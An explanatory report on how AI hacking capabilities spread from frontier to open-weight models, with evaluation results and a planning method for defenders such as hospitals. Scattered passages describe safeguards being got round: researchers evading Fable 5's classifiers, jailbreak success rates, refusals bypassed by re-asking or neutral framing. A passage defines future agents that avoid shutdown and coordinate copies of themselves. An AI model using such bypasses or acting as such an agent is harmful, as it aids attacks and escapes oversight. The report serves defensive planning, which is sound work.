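# Planning defences for AI capabilities that spread to cheaper and open models

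## How a capability passes from one leading model to everyone

Cheaper AI models and models that anyone can download usually gain the abilities of the best model some months later, often with fewer protections against misuse. People who defend hospitals, banks, software or public health can use those months to prepare if they notice a new ability early and start with the defences that take longest. The best measurements of this spread come from cyber security, where a case from 2026 shows the whole process.

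On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because of its skill at hacking. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which launched a programme for sharing the model with selected defenders, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In June Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, to selected users. In November the Beijing company Moonshot AI put its Kimi K3.1 Pro online for anyone to download. On 8 December the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the downloadable model matched Mythos 5 in simulated attacks on computer networks.

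### Terms

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The frontier model is the most capable model at a given date, by some stated measure, so which model holds that title can change, sometimes within weeks. A closed-weight model stays on the servers of its developer or a company that hosts it. Users send requests and receive answers, and the operator can monitor the traffic and cut users off. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model.

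Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, and ban accounts. Only the trained refusals are part of the model's weights, while the other safeguards run on the operator's servers.

In software security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch corrects the flaw, but it protects a computer only once someone has installed it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The vulnerability was a "zero-day", meaning that the maintainers had not known about it. They have since patched it.

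Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that organisations commonly take weeks to months to install a patch after its release. In the meantime, attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw was. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, summarises its October 2026 report that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had done this with the browser Firefox. The model turned fixes that the developers had published, but not yet shipped to users, into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

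### The stages of access

A capability usually begins in an unreleased model. Only the developer's staff and invited outsiders can use it, and the developer can still decide never to release it. At this stage, the developer would lose control mainly through theft of the weights. Anthropic's researchers and some partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the April announcement. Everyone else, including hospitals, could not prepare because they did not know what the model could do. Anthropic has since promised designated US government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, which should give at least one government earlier warning.

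Then the developer may admit chosen partners. Project Glasswing started with about 50 organisations, and in June Anthropic added 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). By October Anthropic was taking applications for three tiers of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An individual researcher with a passport or other photo ID can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work. Only organisations can apply for the two higher tiers. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the highest tier, which allows at most 25 users by default. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

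The developer of a restricted model keeps a great deal of control over it, but not all. Just Security reported that at least one group had reached Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. Deciding who should get access is also difficult. OpenAI runs a similar programme, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the two companies as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders may use the strongest tools. The World Economic Forum's *Anthropic's Mythos moment* pointed out that no globally agreed rules govern that choice.

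Any customer can use a public but monitored model. On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model at two stages, to selected defenders as Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, and to the public as Claude Fable 5, behind classifiers. These are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request about cyber security, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also keeps all traffic for 30 days to find attacks spread over many requests.

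Such safeguards can fail, but the developer can then withdraw the model from everyone, repair them and bring it back, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its classifiers. The US government learned of this and on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for every customer, as it explained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic thought the order unjustified because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)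 that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests.

A downloadable model that needs a data centre cannot be repaired that way. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer places it in the 3-trillion-parameter class (a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights). Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, the weights fill about 1.5 terabytes, while a good gaming card has a few tens of gigabytes of memory. The model is therefore too large for home computers, but anyone who can rent servers can run it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that AISI put the cost of each successful simulated attack at about $42. A company that hosts the model can monitor its customers,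 but a customer who dislikes this can go elsewhere.

A developer's last chance to act is before it publishes a model's weights. Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The effect is hard to judge because nobody outside Moonshot has tested a version without the cut. In AISI's tests, the released model still at least matched Mythos 5 and refused none of the tasks.

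Finally, the capability reaches a model that runs on ordinary hardware. Anyone with a good desktop computer can then use it offline, with no host to keep logs and no rental bill to trace, and no one, including the developer, can withdraw it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. That finding is about general performance, so a particular skill may take more or less time.

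Not every capability passes through every stage in order, and several models at different stages may share it. Plans should be based on the stage of the most accessible model that has the capability. Anthropic still vets everyone who wants to use Mythos without its cyber safeguards, but since November anyone has been able to download a model with hacking ability of roughly the June standard, at least against networks like the one AISI used, which had no human defenders.

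### Why open release cannot be undone

Most safeguards work because the user's request has to pass through a computer that the operator controls. When people run the weights on their own machines, the operator's filters, monitoring and bans no longer apply. Trained refusals remain in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can often remove them easily with further training. Further training may not even be necessary. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that when the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of AISI's test tasks, the testers just asked again a few times. A developer that discovers a danger after release can publish a safer version but cannot delete the copies of the old one.

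The same property gives open models much of their value. A hospital can run one on its own machines and send no patient data to an outside company. A business can adapt one to a narrow task, pay only for computing, and rely on it from year to year, since no provider can alter or retire it. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June; no government order could have had that effect on a model already on their own servers. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to weights. Open models are also available to defenders whom the restricted programmes leave out. Just Security expresses particular concern about schools, hospitals and utilities with little money for security, and about European governments that had little access to Mythos by the spring.

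AISI counts all this in favour of open release, but still calls the release of a dangerous capability a persistent and irreversible risk. Both judgements seem right. Developers and governments, some of them abroad, make the decision, so an organisation that has to defend itself can only plan for the release.

### The preparation window

The preparation window is the time defenders have between the first sign of a capability at the frontier and its wide availability. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills, and in December it judged that the gap had broadly held. If a defence takes a year to build, defenders therefore have to start before the frontier model appears or accept a period of exposure.

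The window also helps some defenders more than others. During the window, a Glasswing partner can use the restricted model to find and fix flaws in its own software. Everyone else gets a warning but has to rely on other tools.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner named a closely related idea the "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can build up its resistance. Toner was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI out of malicious hands by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and requiring safeguards. She argues that a government can monitor the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters, because training the best model keeps getting more expensive. But the cost of reaching any fixed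 level of capability falls quickly, and an attack on a power grid requires only a fixed level. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Since soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to suspect anyone with a large plot of land, and controls would become more intrusive as they became less effective.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it hinders good uses along with bad ones. They proposed adaptation as a complement to such control. Toner also leaves some room for delay, since holding back open versions of frontier models for months or years makes the buffer end later. Better forecasting makes it start earlier, because defenders can begin as soon as they can clearly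 foresee a capability. By that test, Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun in 2025. The preparation window differs mainly in that it opens only when a capability appears at the frontier.

Much of the disagreement over nonproliferation is therefore about how long to delay a capability's spread. Toner observes that many advocates, when pressed, want a year or two so that defenders can catch up, which is close to the adaptation view. She grants a harder objection, that the buffer may be too short to matter. Several threats could arrive at once, or operators of critical infrastructure could be unable to change their practices in time. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and defenders would then get no warning from frontier models.

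### The steps of a plan

A plan built on the preparation window has six steps. Take a hospital group that read Anthropic's announcement in April 2026.

1. Describe the capability without naming a product. Here it might be the ability to find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write a working exploit for it, with no expert help.
2. Estimate the lag, meaning the time until cheaper and downloadable models can do the same, and what each use will then cost an attacker. AISI's measurements through most of 2025 had open-weight models six to ten months behind, though it published them only in July 2026, so in April the hospital would have had to guess.
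3. Fix a date. Six to ten months from April runs from October 2026 to February 2027, and Moonshot published its weights in November. Counting back from the early end of that range by the time each defence takes gives the day to start work on it.
4. Judge which attackers will use the capability. An extortion gang and a foreign intelligence service want different things from a hospital, and some groups that could use a new tool will stay with old methods that still work.
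5. Choose defences that would stop or slow those attackers, and begin with the ones that take longest.
6. Set triggers, which are observable events, agreed in advance, that set off a planned action. If an open-weight model completes a named test attack, for instance, the hospital cuts the time it allows for installing urgent patches from weeks to days, without calling a meeting to decide whether it should.

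## Describing threats by capability level instead of product name

A plan of this kind starts by describing what attackers may soon be able to do. A capability statement does this in one sentence that gives the task, the conditions, the success rate, the cost and who has access. The hospital group can check the statement against published tests and keep using it when a company renames or replaces a model.

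### Why product names make poor planning units

If the hospital had written "Mythos-class attacks" into its plan in April 2026, the phrase would have covered another company's product within weeks. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also solved 71.4% of expert-level hacking challenges, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news.

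The name "Mythos Preview" covered more than one checkpoint, or saved version of the model. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reported in May that AISI had tested a newer checkpoint. It completed the same simulated attack in six of ten attempts, and it completed an industrial attack that the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the stronger checkpoint as the one that Project Glasswing's partners had received on 7 April. Evidently, AISI's first results came from a weaker model than the partners were already using, and the improvement did not reflect a month's progress.

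The mix-up also contributed to a public argument over whether GPT-5.5 matched Mythos. Some sceptics said it did, and they were right about the early checkpoint. But Epoch AI put the April version of Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. These estimates are rough, with 90% ranges of 3 to 13 months for Mythos and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

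One model can also have two names, since Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ only in their safeguards.

### The harness problem

A product name also leaves out the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Without a harness, a model can answer questions about a program but can't reliably run code or finish a long task. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that Niels Provos used a harness to replicate findings from Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, two models already on sale to the public. The startup Aisle claims that widely available models in a harness matched or exceeded what Mythos found in some open-source programs.

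Replications like these prove less than a discovery from scratch, because recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already shown where to look. Epoch AI describes some of Aisle's evidence as small open models recognising several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Still, older models were clearly good at finding flaws. When Mythos Preview searched curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had reportedly scanned before, it found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools. Mythos Preview had a much clearer lead in writing exploits, so a good harness probably closes more of the gap in finding flaws than in exploiting them.

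A capability statement should therefore assume the best harness an attacker could get. Elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's best performance, matters for the same reason. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was still improving when it reached the test's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). A model that fails a test may pass with more tokens or better tools.

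### Scales for measuring a capability

AISI sorts its smaller hacking tests into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. A year later, AISI measured a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert challenges. The levels are easy to explain to a hospital's board. However, each challenge tests only one skill, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

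How hard a task is for humans is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. The security company Irregular grades the challenges in its FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware, from Easy to Elite. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium, 39% of Hard and none of Elite. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14% on Easy, 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard, improving slightly as the rated difficulty rose. Failure on an easy task therefore doesn't mean that a model will fail on harder ones.

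#### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which evaluators test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. In its first tests, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

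The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Failures also need careful interpretation. The early checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office systems of "Cooling Tower", the industrial range, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

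AISI then built harder ranges. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them, "Doing Life", as a small corporate network that follows baseline security guidance, with real-time antivirus on every machine and the weaker login methods switched off. Martin reports that Mythos 5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and came close to completing a more difficult version. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%.

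Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. It represents a company with sensitive research and has separate account systems for its corporate, management and research networks. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has no planted route for the attacker to find, unlike the earlier range The Last Ones.

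The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and were given only the objective of recovering the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that the successful models devised new techniques and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

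Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company with the same protections:

- Antivirus-type software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion.
- AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored logins, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The network had no cloud services, on which most organisations now rely.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

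The result is therefore good evidence about taking over a hardened network from a favourable starting position, weaker evidence about getting in from outside, and no evidence about evading a security team.

#### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Evaluators time experts on many tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

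This scale suits forecasting because evaluators can keep adding longer tasks. According to Tokenfeed, AISI had estimated that the cyber time horizon doubled every eight months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Growth from one hour to 32 hours takes five doublings, or 40 months at the slower rate and just under 24 at the faster one.

A time horizon doesn't account for the conditions of an attack, so a 20-hour attack on an unmonitored network counts the same as a 20-hour attack on one monitored by a security team. The usual 50% success rate may also be the wrong threshold for the threat. An attacker who can easily retry may need only one success in twenty attempts, and so can use a model on tasks longer than its 50% horizon.

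#### ExploitBench

ExploitBench measures how far a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Evaluators give the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and the model builds the most powerful exploit it can. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how the benchmark grades the result in 16 stages, from reproducing a crash, through reading and writing memory at will, to running any code the attacker chooses.

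The stages show progress that a pass-or-fail test would miss, but an average over them can mislead. A score of 50% might mean that a model got halfway with every vulnerability, or that it took full control with half and got nowhere with the rest. An attacker would much prefer a model of the second kind. A planner should look for the share of vulnerabilities on which the model reached the final stage.

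A model's rank on ExploitBench can differ from its rank at finding flaws or attacking networks, which the benchmark does not test. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 at 40.7%. On a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

Epoch AI combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, a cyber version of its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is useful for comparing models over time, and it produced the estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend. A hospital can't do much with a score alone, because it doesn't correspond to any particular thing an attacker can do.

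### Developers' own thresholds

AI developers also define capability levels, mainly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical levels for cyber security. A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical.

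An outside organisation would struggle to apply this definition because it gives no success rate or cost, and does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one must be. Two careful readers could disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is Critical. Given only an objective, the model used new techniques to take over Zero Energy, which suggests that it is. But nobody was defending that network, and the model solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges.

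Anthropic and Google DeepMind each use their own framework to assess their models, so a threshold at one company does not translate directly to the other. A third-party test makes comparison easier. Irregular's CyScenarioBench requires a model to complete whole attacks, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that its scores are comparable between developers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. Irregular later measured 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

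Defenders can directly use a developer's public announcement that it can't rule out its highest capability level. The announcement gives the hospital a dated event that can start its preparations, even if the hospital would have set the threshold differently.

### A level defined before it exists

A planner can define a capability level that no model has yet reached. In March 2026 a group of researchers defined one for what they called highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. Such an agent would carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, as skilfully as a sophisticated criminal group or possibly an intelligence agency. It would also have to set up its own servers, coordinate copies of itself, obtain money and computing power, avoid shutdown and adapt to new defences.

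Evaluators can test those abilities separately to see how much of the level models have already reached. The Zero Energy runs tested part of the hacking ability. The Astra models attacked a hardened network unaided, but the attacks lasted only hours or days, and nobody was trying to find the models. The runs did not test whether either model could pay for its own servers or survive an attempt to shut it down.

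The researchers extended trends in which task length doubled every seven or eight months, and guessed that such agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. If doublings now take 4.7 months, the same growth would take about three fifths as long as it would with eight-month doublings. An early definition is most useful for defences that take years, because defenders can start on them before any model passes the test.

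### Three statements in place of "Mythos-class attacks"

The phrase "Mythos-class attacks" mixes at least three abilities that call for different defences. The hospital could replace it with these statements, all of which assume a publicly available harness and no expert help:

1. Given a newly published security fix for a widely used browser, an AI model builds an exploit that runs the attacker's code, for at least half of such fixes, at under $2,000 per working exploit, and anyone can download the model.
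2. From a starting point inside a small company network with antivirus software but nobody watching, an AI model takes full control in at least one attempt in ten, at under $200 per success, and anyone can download the model.
3. Given the code of a widely used program that experts and older AI tools have already searched, an AI model finds a serious unknown vulnerability and proves it with a working exploit, in at least one program in ten, at under $10,000 per program searched, and only vetted users can get the model without safeguards.

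The numbers are planning choices. The hospital picks the level at which it would act differently, then looks for evidence that a model has reached it.

The evidence is strongest for network takeover. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed Doing Life in three of ten attempts, at about $42 per successful attack. If that price excludes the failed attempts, the full cost of a success is nearer $140, which is still under the limit. The hospital can treat this statement as having been true since November 2026.

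The browser statement is probably close to true. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced Firefox exploits for roughly $1,000 each, which meets the price limit, but that figure doesn't show how often the model failed. The hospital needs to know what share of fixes became working exploits before marking the statement as met.

Finding unknown flaws is the hardest of these abilities to measure. In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. It looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing's partners to spend on searching. Better models and more searching would both raise the count, so the statement includes a cost per program, which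 would separate the two effects.

The access part needs updating most often, and for a public model it depends on how well the safeguards work. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so its results do not show what an ordinary customer can do. OpenAI reports that in its own tests with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still succeeded, though someone who keeps trying risks detection.

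Refusals can also depend on how the user presents the task, so an attacker may get help by describing the work neutrally. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

### Two common errors

The statement "AI will enable sophisticated attacks on hospitals" is too vague to test. It could be judged true in 2024 or false in 2030, depending on what a reader means by "sophisticated" and "enable", so a hospital could not use it to decide when to act. One way to check a statement for vagueness is to ask two colleagues separately whether a particular published result makes it true. If they disagree, the wording needs to be more precise.

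Other capability descriptions are too closely tied to one benchmark. Suppose the hospital had decided in July 2026 to act when a model scored 90% on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview's 57.2% was the best result in CAISI's comparison. Later that month, top US models averaged 76.2%, apparently on the same benchmark, as Shen reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then scored 100%. The benchmark was saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

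The perfect score also exaggerated what the model could do with new flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. A score can also understate a model's capability, because some benchmarks have a ceiling well below 100%. Noze reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of exploit-writing, but the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow the required exploit in the default setting. On that basis, Astra reached about two thirds of the possible score.

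Ranges also become outdated. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". A hospital's threat statement lasts longer if it describes the ability itself, with the dated benchmark result kept beside it as current evidence. For exploits, the statement can specify vulnerabilities that became public in the past three months. The hospital can then leave its wording unchanged, although evaluators have to renew the test.

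## How far open models trail the leading ones

Once the hospital group has described a capability, it needs to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model that has it. Researchers use past cases to estimate how far open models lag behind the leading ones. Recent estimates range from three to ten months, and most of those for hacking fall between four and seven. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers tested and how they measured the lag.

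### Counting months and counting points

The lag is the number of months between the release of the best open-weight model of the day and that of the earliest closed-weight model that scored as high on the same tests. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On AISI's short hacking tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February, so it trailed by just over four months.

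This method measures gaps that open models have already closed, while a planner wants to know how long today's gap will last. Past gaps are a reliable guide to that only if open-weight developers keep up their pace. The method also leaves out every capability that no open model has reached yet, and some of those may have the longest lags.

Researchers also report the gap in points on a common scale, which shows how much more the frontier model can do on a given day. Epoch AI found that, between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind on its general scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Dividing the gap by the frontier's rate of improvement converts points into months. Epoch AI estimated in September that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months.

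If the frontier moved twice as fast, the same 8-point gap would equal a lag of only about three and a half months. A similar speed-up may have happened in 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a score that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put above the earlier trend. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in. OpenAI's o3, for example, went from 144 to 147 between two editions of the data. Still, a lag measured in months can shrink just because the frontier has sped up, even if open models remain as far behind in ability.

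Yet Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months for that period, not seven. Most of the difference comes from how it treats near-ties. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Scores are uncertain because they rest on a limited set of tests, so Epoch AI resamples the test results many times and recalculates every score. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, it counts as having caught up. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The remaining month is unsurprising, since 14 points a year is a long-run average and the frontier advances in jumps.

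The measured lag can depend heavily on whether small score differences count. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by score alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But if differences of less than three points count as ties, the earliest better models are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from 5 February, and the lag drops to two and a half months.

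Both rules are valid, but the strict one estimates when an open model has probably caught up, while the lenient one estimates when it may have. Defenders who would rather be early than late should use the lenient rule.

### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the general lag at about three months (3.5 before rounding), averaged over the period since January 2023. The 90% interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the gap in points was 7, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for a while. The rise from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, especially as Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates.

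Epoch AI gives two reasons why even four months may understate the gap. Leading companies don't always release their best models, and the index can include only models with enough public results. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are not public, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones.

A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks supports the concern about public scores. It measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score, such as 50%, to when an open model did. Across about 110 such measurements, open models trailed by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

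The longer figure also has weaknesses. Few benchmarks had tested every important model, so the analysts had to judge which crossings to accept. Some of the "private" benchmarks were not fully private. To keep their questions secret, some evaluators ran Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Even so, planners who rely only on public scores will probably underestimate how far open models trail the frontier at general work.

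The lag also differs between skills. Epoch AI tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and found open-weight models about seven months behind. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but similar in cyber skills to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which puts it six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber skills.

### Hacking ability

AISI's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag combined two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, with 18 at technical non-expert level, 25 at apprentice, 19 at practitioner and 8 at expert level. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the leading models of four months earlier at every level. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

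The other test was the 32-step range The Last Ones, where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, at roughly half the cost per run. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber skills even when new. DeepSeek's lag on this range was therefore longer than seven months, and the headline estimate describes only the best open model.

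AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The low end of its four-to-seven-month estimate comes from short tasks and the high end from long ones, so the spread is not a margin of error. The older estimate of six to ten months came from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI calculated its four-month figure differently. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, which lets it compare models that took different tests. On its scale, a model that gains 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task, so it would solve about 91% of the tasks at a level where it used to solve half. CAISI and AISI used different tasks but arrived at the same closed model, Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month figure for GLM-5.2 more credible.

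Lyptus Research measured the lag in time horizons. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which summarises the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts just over three hours. The open-weight GLM-5, from February 2026, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. In the study, time horizons for recent models also doubled every 5.7 months, so the frontier models could handle tasks about twice as long as GLM-5 could.

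In October 2026 Epoch AI applied its cyber index to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the model scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), describing the same result in *The Epoch Brief*, write that it matched the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If those months are counted back from October rather than from August, GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind when it was released.

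### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published joint early results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes ran only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

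On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it did not reach the final stage, running any code the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on another model's answers about subjects other than hacking.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten.

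These results give very different lags for a single model:

- Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish the range, in April, so by the test of finishing at least once, Kimi K3 was about three months behind.
- Its average of 17 steps was close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 had managed, which makes the lag about five months.
- For exploits that take full control, nobody could calculate a lag, because Kimi K3 had not produced any.

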